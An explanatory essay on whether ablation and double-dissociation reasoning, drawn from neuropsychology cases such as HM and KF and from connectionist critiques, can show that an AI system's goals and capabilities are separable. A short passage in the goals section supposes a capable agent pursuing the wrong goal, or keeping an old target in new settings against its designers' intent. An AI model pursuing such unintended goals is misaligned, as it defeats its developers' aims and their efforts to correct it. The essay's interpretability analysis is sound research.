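# Double dissociation and its connectionist critique: can ablation show that an AI system's goals and capabilities are separate?

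## Lesions, dissociations, goals and capabilities: the basic ideas

Double dissociation is a pattern of evidence from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects thought and behaviour. One patient loses ability A but keeps ability B, while another loses B but keeps A. Neuropsychologists have long taken such pairs as a sign that the two abilities depend on different systems in the healthy mind. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now do similar damage on purpose, switching off part of a network to see what goes wrong. If removing one part changes what the network pursues, and removing another changes only how well it performs, does that show that the network contains a goal part and a capability part?

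Whether ablation can show that an AI system's goals and capabilities are separate depends on what those terms mean, and on assumptions about damage that fit brains and artificial networks in different ways.

### Lesions and dissociations

A lesion is damage to part of a brain or network, as when a stroke destroys a patch of cortex. An ablation is a lesion that a researcher makes in an artificial network to learn what the missing part contributed, for example by holding one unit at zero and counting the new errors.

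In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs performance on one task much more than on another. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed an example in which damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs discrimination by sight but spares touch. Teuber thought this was weak evidence that the temporal lobes specialise in vision, because they might serve both senses, with sight more vulnerable to damage. A lesion elsewhere that impaired touch and spared sight would provide better evidence, and Teuber named the combined pattern double dissociation. The philosopher Martin Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, defines it as a pattern in which patient A performs normally on Task I and poorly on Task II, while patient B, whose lesion is in a different place, shows the opposite.

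The condition about place suited Teuber, who was asking where in the brain a function sits and whether that region does anything else. Cognitive neuropsychologists, whose research programme emerged in the 1960s, ask instead what components the normal mind has, wherever they are in the brain. They kept the pair of patients with opposite impairments but dropped the condition about place. Davies argues that lesion sites can still add weight, because damage in two different places may be stronger evidence for separate components than the same test scores alone. In an artificial network the experimenter chooses the lesion site, so applying Teuber's stricter version takes almost no extra work.

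Teuber also wrote of "conclusive proof", which was too strong. Davies treats the move from opposite deficits to separate components as an inference to the best explanation, so rival explanations remain possible. One rival is the resource artefact, in which two tasks share a single resource but respond differently to its loss. A cross-over, in which patient A does better than patient B on one task and worse on the other, rules out this explanation.

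The components are usually called modules. A module contributes somewhat independently to the whole and can be damaged on its own, like the amplifier in a stereo system of separate boxes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word more strictly, for components that also have several other properties, such as handling only one kind of input. In a distributed network, each function depends on many units and each unit serves many functions. For example, a network that forms past tenses might use the same connections for "walked" and "went". Chater and Ganis (1991) reserve "fully distributed" for a system that does not decompose into isolable subsystems. They argue that even such a system can show a double dissociation, and that where modules do exist, the lesion data may badly misrepresent them.

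### How a network learns, and what an experimenter can remove

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its own activity. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in an example, scores the error in the output, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a game-playing agent, the program uses reward instead of error. It repeats this process many times. Nobody has to assign a job to any unit, so if the finished network has a division of labour, researchers must discover it after training.

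The simplest ablation holds a unit's activity at zero. Another works on the weights: Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zero a chosen fraction of one weight matrix, from a quarter up to the whole, which gives graded damage. An experimenter can also remove a direction. The activity of *n* units at one moment is a list of *n* numbers, and so a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units. To ablate a direction *v* of length one, the experimenter subtracts from the activity *h* whatever lies along it:

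h′ = h − (v · h)v

Every unit may change a little, but everything at right angles to *v* stays the same. The same idea applies to subspaces, which are sets of several directions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, transform the activity with a matrix, set the coordinates of interest to zero and transform it back.

Researchers can also ablate whole layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads a running vector and adds its own contribution, so that xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ. Ablating the layer means leaving out cᵢ and passing xᵢ along unchanged. This often does little harm because such additive networks behave like a collection of shorter paths, a point that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) repeats from earlier work. To guard against misreadings, the paper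 adds a control that compares the ablation with a meaningless disturbance of the same size, to see whether the damage comes from losing the layer's content or merely from disturbing the vector by that amount.

An experimenter who ablates a unit must also choose what to replace its activity with. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average activity, or its activity on another input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these on one scale for models that judge statements true or false. At +1 the part carries its normal signal, at 0 the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer. The positions of zero and average ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt, so an experimenter who thinks they have deleted a signal may only have weakened it, or may have partly reversed it. The −1 end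 is a case of activation patching, which replaces a network's internal activity on one input with activity recorded on another. Patching matters for the question about goals because it can insert a new signal as well as remove the old one.

### Three assumptions about damage

Davies lists three assumptions that cognitive neuropsychologists rely on when they draw conclusions about the normal mind from patients: modularity, subtractivity and universality. None of them applies unchanged to artificial networks.

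Modularity is the assumption that the normal system consists of somewhat independent components. In an artificial network, this assumption becomes a hypothesis that can be tested at a stated level of description. Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels. Unit-level modularity requires different functions to occupy different units. Orthogonal modularity requires only that the functions occupy separate subspaces after some rotation of the activation space. Linear modularity also allows transformations whose new axes are not at right angles. A network can lack unit-level modularity and still have the other two kinds, since a rotation can spread two independent computations over every unit while leaving each in its own subspace. Such a network is distributed in the everyday sense, but not fully distributed in Chater and Ganis's sense. It also complicates Teuber's condition about lesion sites,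 because two lesions in different directions of activation space may affect exactly the same units.

There is some evidence that modules can appear without anyone designing them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning draw on largely distinct neurons in six large models. All four are capabilities, so the finding leaves open whether a goal has its own neurons.

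Subtractivity is the assumption that damage removes components and adds none, so that what is left works as before. A patient's workaround need not violate this assumption if it only uses old components in new ways. Artificial networks fit the assumption better than brains in one respect, because after an ablation the remaining weights stay exactly as they were unless someone trains the network further. But Roll and colleagues warn that the remaining parts now receive altered input, possibly of a kind that never occurred in training. These parts may therefore behave differently even though their weights are the same.

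Interpretability researchers have often seen later components compensate for an ablated one, which they call self-repair. This looks like a breach of subtractivity, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it comes from components that already counteract the signal in the intact model. When the signal is removed, their counteraction disappears too. Similar counteraction seems common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote and adjusts the correction to the strength of that layer's contribution. The effect of an ablation therefore combines the loss of a part with the changed response of everything downstream, so treating it as "what the part did" is a simplification, though sometimes a harmless one.

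Universality is the assumption that all normal people share the same cognitive architecture. Neuropsychologists need it because patient A and patient B are different people, and nobody tested either as thoroughly before the injury as after. The artificial case is easier because a researcher can copy one trained network, lesion the copies in different ways and compare each with the intact original.

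Generalising from one network to others requires the assumption again. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with the same architecture and training recipe that differed only in the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The models did a task about equally well, but by one strict criterion, the smallest set of attention heads (components that carry information between words) sufficient for the answer had two heads in some models and three in others. In one model the number went from two to three and back during later training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a milder difference, in which two training runs learn the same features along different directions, so a rotation would match them up. On either account, finding that unit 212 holds the goal in one network is little evidence about what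 unit 212 does in another.

### Goals, capabilities and dispositions

In an ablation study, a system's goal is the end its behaviour serves, judged by how it chooses when outcomes or their value change. Suppose a robot drives to its charging station wherever someone puts the station, and stops going once its battery is full. It behaves as though charging were its goal, unlike a robot that keeps driving to the station's old location. This definition applies whether or not the robot wants anything.

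A capability is what a system can achieve once someone sets it a target. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* defines this more exactly. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They also propose a behavioural test of whether an output is directed at X. The output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and stay the same when the input changes in other ways. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would also answer correctly, but it would fail the test because its answer would stay the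 same when the numbers changed.

This test concerns a single task, so it is narrower than a test for a goal, but it shows why capabilities are hard to measure. On Harding and Sharadin's account, outputs that were not attempts at the task do not count against the capability, and an evaluator should exclude them before scoring. If an ablation halves an agent's score, the agent may have become less capable, or it may be pursuing a different goal as skilfully as before, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone. Goals are no easier to isolate, since an agent that can no longer act gives little evidence of the goal it was pursuing.

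A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering the user. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call these tendencies propensities and give them a different mathematics from capabilities. More capability never hurts: the probability of success follows a rising curve, σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

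σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

and rescale the result so that success peaks between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system and a reckless one both choose badly, even if both can do the arithmetic.

Dispositions are fairly weak evidence about goals. A language model might flatter users because its behaviour is aimed at winning their approval, or only because flattering phrases were common in its training. To tell which, one would have to arrange for flattery to no longer win approval and see whether the model stops flattering.

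### Three claims about separateness

People who call goals and capabilities separate may mean any of three things. A satellite navigation device makes the differences easy to see.

The weakest claim is that one can describe what a system pursues without describing how well it pursues it. "It is taking us to Leeds" and "it is bad at avoiding traffic" are different remarks. This claim implies little about the system's internal workings, because both remarks could apply to a device that contained only a fixed list of turns ending in Leeds, with no destination stored anywhere.

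A stronger claim is that goals and capabilities depend on separate parts of the system. In an ordinary navigation device, the destination is stored in one place in memory and the map and route-finder are stored elsewhere, so a fault can erase the destination and spare the map and route-finder, or the reverse. Ablation studies bear most directly on this claim.

The claim about replacement is stronger in a different way. It is that if York replaces Leeds in the memory cell, the device will plan the new route as competently as the old one. Wiping the cell can't establish this, because it would show only that the device needs the cell, not whether the cell accepts a new value. Successful replacement wouldn't prove that the parts are separate either, since retraining might turn a network to a new target and preserve its skill while altering nearly every weight. Separability, the claim that ablation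 results would have to support, combines the two stronger claims that goals and capabilities rest on different internal parts and that each can change without the other.

A developer might discover that a capable agent pursues the wrong goal. If the agent's goals and capabilities are separable, the developer might be able to correct the goal and keep the skill. But further training that improved only the skill would make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. If the same weights serve both, retraining one is likely to disturb the other, perhaps in ways nobody intended. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain goal parts at all, so developers can't assume either case.

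The same problem arises when conditions change. An agent with a separate goal part may keep pursuing its old target in an unfamiliar setting and reach it efficiently, even where that target no longer matches what its designers intended. An agent whose apparent goal was a set of habits may perform badly there. Before conditions changed, the same description could have fitted both agents.

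## Memory and reading patients: when opposite deficits point to separate systems

In the 1960s, the dominant model of memory had two stages. New information entered a short-term store, which holds a few items for seconds, and could reach long-term memory only from there. A rival model would add a second route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store. Both stores work in healthy people, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour which model is right. Two patients with opposite deficits did much to settle the question, and they are probably still the best case for inferring separate systems from such a pair.

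### Two memory patients

Patient HM had had epileptic seizures since he was 10 that drugs did not control. In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, probably including the front two-thirds of the hippocampus. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that HM could no longer form lasting memories. He read the same magazines over and over without finding them familiar, and half an hour after lunch he could not remember eating. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. But on a standard test of learning word pairs he scored zero on the hard pairs, did badly on the easy ones and did not improve with practice.

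His short-term memory was intact. His digit span, the longest string of digits he could repeat, was six forwards and five backwards, according to Davies. Scoville and Milner found that their most severely affected patients could remember a three-figure number for several minutes, as long as nobody distracted them.

HM's case is consistent with the two-stage model. If long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something else, the operation may have removed only that extra part. But the model rules out the reverse case, a patient who learns normally despite a badly damaged short-term store, because in the model new information reaches long-term memory only through that store. When the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington suggested to her colleague Tim Shallice that she had found such a patient, he later recalled telling her that this was theoretically impossible.

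The patient, KF, was 28 and had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, found that he could reliably repeat only one spoken item. He repeated two digits correctly on 12 trials out of 20, three digits on 6 and four digits on 1. Yet on the word-pair test that HM had failed, KF scored 14.5, while the average for his age group was 15.72, with a standard deviation of 2.81. He learned a list of ten spoken words in 7 attempts, compared with an average of 9 for healthy people, and two months later he still recalled seven of the words.

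Warrington and Shallice tested other explanations for KF's deficit. To check whether he was mishearing the digits, they read him long lists at one item per second and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular digit or letter. He missed one of 40 targets and tapped wrongly once in 120 other items. To check whether he had trouble saying the answers, they had him point to digits on a card instead, which brought no consistent improvement. When he had to report only one digit of a pair, without knowing in advance which, he succeeded on only 8 of 20 trials.

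KF repeated more pairs of digits when they were presented more slowly: 8 out of 30 at two digits per second, 20 at one per second and 29 at one every two seconds. Experiments on healthy people had already shown that slower presentation helps recall from long-term memory but not from the short-term store. Warrington and Shallice concluded that KF did better in conditions that favoured recall from his long-term memory. If they were right, he was doing a "short-term" task partly with his long-term memory, so his score did not measure short-term memory alone.

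HM and KF therefore form a cross-over, because HM had a longer digit span than KF, and KF was better at learning word pairs. After KF, the evidence favoured models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store used for repeating speech. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) tested whether the short-term store serves as a general workspace for thinking, and called the findings from KF the "most devastating evidence" against that idea.

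KF had lost only part of his short-term memory. When Warrington and Shallice showed him printed digits at the usual rate, he repeated 19 pairs out of 20, and they suggested that a separate visual short-term store might explain this. HM's case needs a similar qualification. *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited* (2014) reports tests of five patients with amnesia and concludes that remembering how items relate to each other, even briefly, depends on an intact hippocampus. KF and HM are good evidence that repeating spoken items and forming lasting memories depend on different systems, but weaker evidence for a clean split between all short-term and all long-term memory. A later patient, JB, supports the narrower conclusion. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* (2017) presents her as evidence that inferring separate components from damage works for the short-term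 storage of speech sounds, and leaves open whether it works for more complex abilities.

### Two reading patients

A similar argument applies to reading aloud. English has regular words such as "mint", irregular words such as "pint", and pronounceable non-words such as "slint", which nobody can have memorised. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, uses two patients to illustrate how someone can read some of these types well and others poorly. KT read 100% of regular words and non-words but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

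The dual-route model explains both deficits. One route looks up the stored pronunciation of a known word, and the other converts letters into sounds by rule. A reader whose look-up route is damaged can still pronounce "mint" and the made-up word "slint" by rule, but will rhyme "pint" with "mint". If the rule route is damaged instead, the reader still knows how to say "pint" but cannot work out "slint".

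An earlier patient, GR, had provided evidence against a theory of reading, as KF did against a theory of memory. Most theorists assumed that readers must turn print into sound before they can reach its meaning. GR, who had a missile wound to the left side of his brain, read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". As Davies points out, GR got none of the sounds in "guilty" right but came close to its meaning, so he must have had some way to get from print to meaning without going through sound.

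KF and GR were each enough to put a theory in serious difficulty, because the theory implied that no such patient could exist. A patient with the opposite deficit is useful because he makes it harder to explain the first patient's deficit by task difficulty. KF's deficit alone could mean that one system handles both repetition and learning, and that repetition suffers first because it is harder. HM makes this hard to believe, because he found repetition much easier than learning.

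### One resource and two curves

Shallice called this kind of explanation a resource artefact. His example, which Davies quotes, is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are more demanding to read, so this pattern does not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

Suppose one system performs two tasks using a resource *r*, which is 100 in a healthy person and falls with damage, to a minimum of 0. Each task has a curve that gives its score at every value of *r*. The curves can have any shape, as long as more resource never lowers a score.

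The curves can still have quite different shapes. Suppose the score on Task I is 100 as long as *r* is at least 60, falls in a straight line to 0 as *r* drops from 60 to 40, and stays at 0 below that, while the score on Task II always equals *r*.

| Resource left | Task I | Task II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (healthy person) | 100 | 100 |
| 70 (patient A, mild damage) | 100 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
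| 30 (patient B, severe damage) | 0 | 30 |

Patients A and B have different degrees of damage to the same system. A is 30 points better at Task I than at Task II, and B is 30 points better at Task II than at Task I. The clue that only one system is involved is that A does better than B on both tasks. Anyone who looked only at the differences within each patient would see two opposite single dissociations and might infer two systems.

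A cross-over excludes this explanation. Let *f* and *g* be the curves for Tasks I and II, and let patients A and B have resources *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>. If A beats B on Task I, then *f*(*r*<sub>A</sub>) > *f*(*r*<sub>B</sub>). A must therefore have more resource than B, because otherwise a curve that never falls would give A a score no higher than B's. If B beats A on Task II, then *g*(*r*<sub>B</sub>) > *g*(*r*<sub>A</sub>), and by the same reasoning B must have more resource than A. These conclusions contradict each other whatever the shapes of the curves, as long as neither falls when the resource rises. HM would have needed more of the shared resource than KF to repeat his six digits, and less than KF to fail at word pairs.

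The differences between the patients must also be reliable. Suppose 80 is the lowest normal score on Task II, and A scores 79 while B scores 81. By the usual labels, A is impaired and B is normal, but the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Davies notes that a double dissociation can therefore meet the textbook definition and still be a resource artefact.

The proof also assumes that the same two curves apply to both patients, which may be false if the patients differed before their injuries. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists such differences among the possible artefacts, along with reorganisation after the injury. Copies of a single artificial network avoid the first problem because they are identical before they are damaged.

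### What a cross-over leaves open

A cross-over shows that differences in a single resource can't explain both patients' results, but it doesn't show that each task has its own system.

Suppose both tasks use two modules, M₁ and M₂, in different proportions. The score on Task I is 80% of M₁'s capacity plus 20% of M₂'s, and Task II has the opposite mixture. If patient A loses half of M₂, the scores are 90 on Task I and 60 on Task II. If patient B loses half of M₁, they are 60 and 90. The scores cross over perfectly, although neither module is specific to either task. Davies calls this a pair of complementary resource artefacts. The proof does not apply because there are two resources.

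A researcher who found the same pattern for a network's goals and capabilities would be right to conclude that the network has at least two parts that lesions can damage separately. In a case like this, it would be a mistake to go further and call one of them the goal part.

A double dissociation does not require discrete parts. Shallice's example is a pair of patients with blind patches in different places. One sees perfectly at 9° from the centre of gaze but not at 15°, and the other has the reverse problem. This is a clear double dissociation, but the cells that deal with 9° and 15° belong to one continuous map of the visual field, so it would be odd to call them separate systems. The patients can have opposite deficits because the effect of damage depends on where it falls on the map as well as how much there is. Bullinaria cites a longer list, given by Shallice in 1988, of non-modular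 systems that can produce dissociations, including overlapping processing regions and coupled systems.

### Two objections

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner doubted that double dissociation could support the conclusions people drew from it. In 1988 they proposed distinguishing what the experimenter varies, how efficiently the underlying mental processes run as a result, and how well the person does on each task. The experimenter never observes the processes, and so has to assume something about how their efficiency affects the scores. For example, a cross-over rules out a single process only if greater efficiency would move the scores on both tasks in the same direction. Dunn and Kirsner (2003) returned to the question in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, and Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) worked out how much depends on such assumptions in *Beyond Existence*.

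Opposite deficits might not point to separate systems. Suppose Task I is reading words aloud, and Task II is naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. Fluent reading interferes with Task II, so a patient who has lost the ability to read could do worse than other people on Task I and better on Task II. Damage to one process would then produce a cross-over.

As a remedy, Dunn and Kirsner proposed collecting more data to look for a pattern they called a reversed association. In this pattern, both scores rise together in one comparison, but one rises and the other falls in another comparison. If strengthening a single process always raises or always lowers a given score, that process can produce either result but not both.

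Comparing patients with healthy people can often rule out the possibility that damage always improves performance on a task. If it did, no patient would be impaired on that task. KF was impaired at repetition and HM at learning, so damage doesn't always improve performance on either. Moderate damage could still harm performance and further damage restore it, but that seems a strange thing to assume about digit span.

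Even a reversed association does not prove that two processes are independent. Dunn and Kirsner thought it did, but Kadlec and van Rooij found a counter-example. Suppose one process has efficiency *p* and a second, tied to it, has efficiency −*p*². A task that depends on their sum has a score of *p* − *p*², which rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. Comparing this task with one that depends on only one of the processes can give a reversed association, even though neither process can change without the other. Goals and capabilities tied together in this way would not be separable.

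Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, instead argues that even a complete double dissociation can occur without separate systems for the two tasks. Suppose the tasks use the same mechanisms except for one tiny component that only the first task uses and another that only the second uses. Damage to either component can abolish the task that uses it and leave the other perfect. Chater compares this to allergies. Some people can eat peanuts but not prawns, and others the reverse, but nobody has separate systems for digesting the two foods.

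This argument is about how much of the system is separate. A lesion study that revealed the tiny components would have found something real, but it would be a mistake to infer from the size of the deficit that the separate part was large.

Chater also gives examples in which neither task has a component of its own. A blister on one part of the hand might spoil a javelin throw but hardly affect putting the shot, and a blister on another part might do the reverse, although both events use the whole hand. Another example is a person who normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. An injury to the right hand ruins the writing, but the person can still pick fruit with the left, while an injury to the legs ruins the fruit-picking, but the person can still write from a chair. The two tasks normally use the same limbs, and they dissociate only because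 each has a different fallback. KF's results at slow speeds suggest that patients do use fallbacks of this kind. This example is harder to dismiss than the prawns, because even the cautious conclusion that each task has some small part of its own would be wrong.

### Inference to the best explanation

Davies replies to the critics that the inference was never supposed to be a proof, since evidence never entails the theory that explains it, in psychology or any other field. He and the psychologist Max Coltheart had made the same reply in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2003). Davies observes that some papers have titles such as "Why double dissociations don't mean much", but none is called "Reaction times don't mean much". He thinks opposite deficits support separate modules if separate modules explain them better than the available rivals do.

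He puts part of this in terms of probability. Let T₁ be the theory that one system performs both tasks, T₂ the theory that there are two systems, and DD the observation of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last ratio compares the probabilities of the two theories before the observation, and the middle ratio is how far the observation shifts that comparison. Davies illustrates this with a simplified brain that has only two locations. He supposes that if there is one system, spread over the whole brain, a pair of patients has a 0.001 chance of showing a double dissociation. If there are two systems, he treats it as equally likely that both are spread out or that each has its own location, which gives a chance of 0.0255. The double dissociation is then 25.5 times as probable on the two-system theory. Learning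 that the patients have damage in different places raises this figure to 50.5, provided that the systems are in the same places in both patients.

Davies made up these numbers for illustration, but they show how strong evidence can fail to settle a question. If the odds were 100 to 1 against there being two systems beforehand, a ratio of 25.5 would only bring them down to about 4 to 1 against.

*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) discusses the complaint that double dissociation presupposes the modularity it is meant to support. The framework also helps here, because the calculation requires only that separate modules have some prior probability and that an injury has a reasonable chance of damaging one and sparing the other. If every module were spread over the whole brain, almost any injury would damage all of them, and studying patients would reveal little about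 how the mind divides.

"It was never a deduction" is a little generous as a description of how researchers have reasoned. Davies himself quotes Shallice's complaint in 1988 that researchers had begun to treat such explanations "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". More recently, *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* (2016) criticises researchers who study concepts for reasoning that if patients with opposite deficits exist, one theory must be false and its rival true. But Davies's reply seems right about how people ought to reason, and it answers the objection that double dissociation is not conclusive.

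Davies's approach is less effective against Chater's objection. It treats two mechanisms that are identical except for tiny unshared parts as one more candidate explanation. But if each tiny part is about as easy to damage as a whole separate system would be, a double dissociation is about as probable under this explanation as under separate systems. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the observation can't help to choose between them. A double dissociation is still evidence against a single undivided resource, but two patients alone will not show whether the tasks share 5% of their machinery or 95%.

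Chater and Davies hold fairly similar views. Chater accepts that evidence from patients can constrain theories, and even thinks a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. KF's dissociation was evidence of roughly this kind against the two-stage model. But Chater rejects a general principle for inferring modules from double dissociations. Davies also rejects a deductive rule, but he keeps the weaker idea that a double dissociation will usually favour separate modules, given some plausible assumptions about how the brain houses them.

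The calculation for a single pair also ignores how many pairs were searched. A clinic with 100 patients has 4,950 possible pairs. On Davies's illustrative figures, we would expect about 5 double dissociations even if there were only one system, and about 126 if there were two. One striking pair from such a search would therefore mean very little, and the useful evidence would be how often such pairs occur. Neuropsychologists often work from single remarkable cases, so it can be hard to know how large the search was. Researchers ablating an artificial network can try thousands of lesions in an afternoon, which makes the problem worse, but they can also count every lesion they try.

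In his 1991 précis, Shallice defends the method by arguing that where cognitive neuropsychology is well developed, its findings agree with those from healthy people, which suggests that possible artefacts have not distorted them much. The memory case supports this argument fairly well. The effect of slow presentation on KF matched what experiments on healthy people had already found about long-term recall, and the main rival theory had implied that a patient like KF could not exist.

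The cases of KT and WB are more open to dispute. Bullinaria points out that modules working in series could explain the two patients' reading as well as parallel routes could, and that there may be many other modular accounts. He also doubts that a separate route for rules is a natural assumption, since a single simulated network trained on all kinds of words learns to pronounce both "mint" and "pint".

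## Two artificial networks that show opposite deficits with a single mechanism

A network that does two jobs might lose either one, depending on the damage, even if it has no separate module for either. Simulations are a good way to test this, because the researcher can find out exactly how the network was organised before the damage.

### Wood's network and Shallice's two conditions

C. C. Wood produced a double dissociation in a small simulated memory in 1978, as Ganis and Chater (1991) recount in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?* The network stored two patterns that differed in the activity of only two units. Removing one of these units damaged the memory of one pattern, and removing the other damaged the memory of the other pattern. Yet both memories depended on the whole set of weights, so neither pattern had its own store.

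Shallice was not persuaded. A brain has so many neurons that no single one is likely to matter much, whereas Wood's result came from two units that carried the whole difference between the patterns. In 1988 Shallice proposed two conditions that a lesion in a distributed network should meet before it counts against the inference from double dissociation. First, each neuron should have had only a small influence on the output before the lesion. Second, the experimenter should not have chosen the damaged neurons by a complex procedure that depends on the dissociation itself, because natural injuries don't happen that way. He thought a double dissociation was very unlikely under these conditions. Wood's network fails the first condition, and Bullinaria suggests that its crucial neurons were themselves acting as modules.

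### A network that draws loops and spirals

Ganis and Chater designed a network to meet both conditions. It draws either a loop or a spiral by producing a series of numbers, each calculated from the two before it:

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

Plotting each number against the previous one gives the drawing. The parameter λ sets how strongly earlier numbers feed back into later ones. The points spiral in towards a fixed point when λ is somewhat below 2, and settle into a closed loop around that point when λ is a little above 2.

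A short calculation shows why the change comes at 2. At the fixed point the series keeps repeating one number, x\*, so x\* = λx\*(1 − x\*), which gives x\* = 1 − 1/λ. Now suppose that x(n) is a small distance e(n) away from x\*. Putting x\* + e(n) into the equation, and ignoring the product of two small distances, leaves

e(n+1) = e(n) − (λ − 1) · e(n−1)

Substituting e(n) = zⁿ gives z² − z + (λ − 1) = 0. If λ is above 1.25, the two solutions are complex numbers, so the points circle around x\*. The solutions are equal in size and multiply to λ − 1, so each has size √(λ − 1). The distance from x\* changes by this factor at a typical step, so it shrinks when λ is below 2 and grows when λ is above 2.

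Near λ = 2 a full circuit takes about six steps, so each circuit multiplies the distance by about (λ − 1)³. With λ = 1.95 the distance shrinks by about 14% per circuit, and with 2.05 it grows by about 16%. Further out, the product that the calculation ignored is no longer small, so the growth stops and the points stay on a loop.

The simplest network for this equation has one unit for each quantity, and losing any unit would ruin both drawings. Ganis and Chater therefore replaced each unit with a group of units whose average activity represents the quantity. They replaced each connection with many weak ones from every unit in one group to every unit in the next. λ is an input, set to 1.95 for a spiral and 2.05 for a loop. Every unit takes part in both drawings and matters equally to each.

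Some of the connections are excitatory, with positive weights, and others are inhibitory, with negative weights. A lesion that removes mostly excitatory connections weakens the feedback, and one that removes mostly inhibitory connections can strengthen it. After any such lesion the network follows the equation

x(n+1) = αλ · x(n) · (1 − β · x(n−1))

where α and β depend on the damage. The β makes the drawing larger or smaller but leaves its type unchanged, since writing y for βx removes it from the equation. Only α can turn a loop into a spiral or a spiral into a loop. The table gives the effective feedback, αλ, after two opposite lesions.

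| Lesion | Input for a spiral (1.95) | Input for a loop (2.05) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (α = 1) | 1.95, draws a spiral | 2.05, draws a loop |
| Mostly excitatory connections (α = 0.95) | 1.85, draws a spiral | 1.95, draws a spiral |
| Mostly inhibitory connections (α = 1.05) | 2.05, draws a loop | 2.15, draws a loop |

One damaged copy has lost loops and kept spirals, and the other shows the reverse. This is a cross-over, although both lesions changed only the amount of feedback. The proof that one resource cannot produce a cross-over assumed that more of the resource never lowers a score. That assumption is false here, because more feedback lowers the score on spirals.

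Dunn and Kirsner had worried about this kind of case. Comparing performance with that of a healthy system often helps with patients, but it would not reveal the problem here. The intact network receives a different λ for each figure and so draws both perfectly, which means that neither lesion improves performance on either.

### How far the example goes

Ganis and Chater built this network by hand and chose two tasks that lie just either side of a boundary, so a change of about 2.5% in the feedback is enough to stop the network performing one of them. They accept that one such system does not prove that a large and biologically plausible class of networks behaves the same way, but they point out that a real neural circuit can produce different behaviours when a chemical signal changes its overall settings. It may be hard to imagine a change of settings that turns one way of reading into another,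 but they reply that the link between loops and spirals is easy to see only in hindsight.

Random damage would not usually produce both deficits in a large version of the network. Where the excitatory connections outweigh the inhibitory ones, removing a random tenth of all connections lowers the average weight by roughly a tenth, which abolishes loops. To abolish spirals, a lesion has to affect inhibition more than excitation. This could happen by chance if the individual weights were large and nearly cancelled out. Ganis and Chater give two sets of eight weights that each add up to 1. In one set no weight is larger than 0.4, while in the other the weights range from −7 to 6, so losing a single connection could greatly change the total. With many small weights, abolishing spirals would take something like a chemical imbalance that mainly affects inhibition.

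They suggest testing whether people can do both tasks at once. Their network can't draw a loop and a spiral together, because λ has only one value at a time. If people can do two tasks at once, a system like this probably doesn't explain a double dissociation between them. Failure would be much less informative, because nobody can draw both figures at once with the same hand, even if the brain has a separate module for each.

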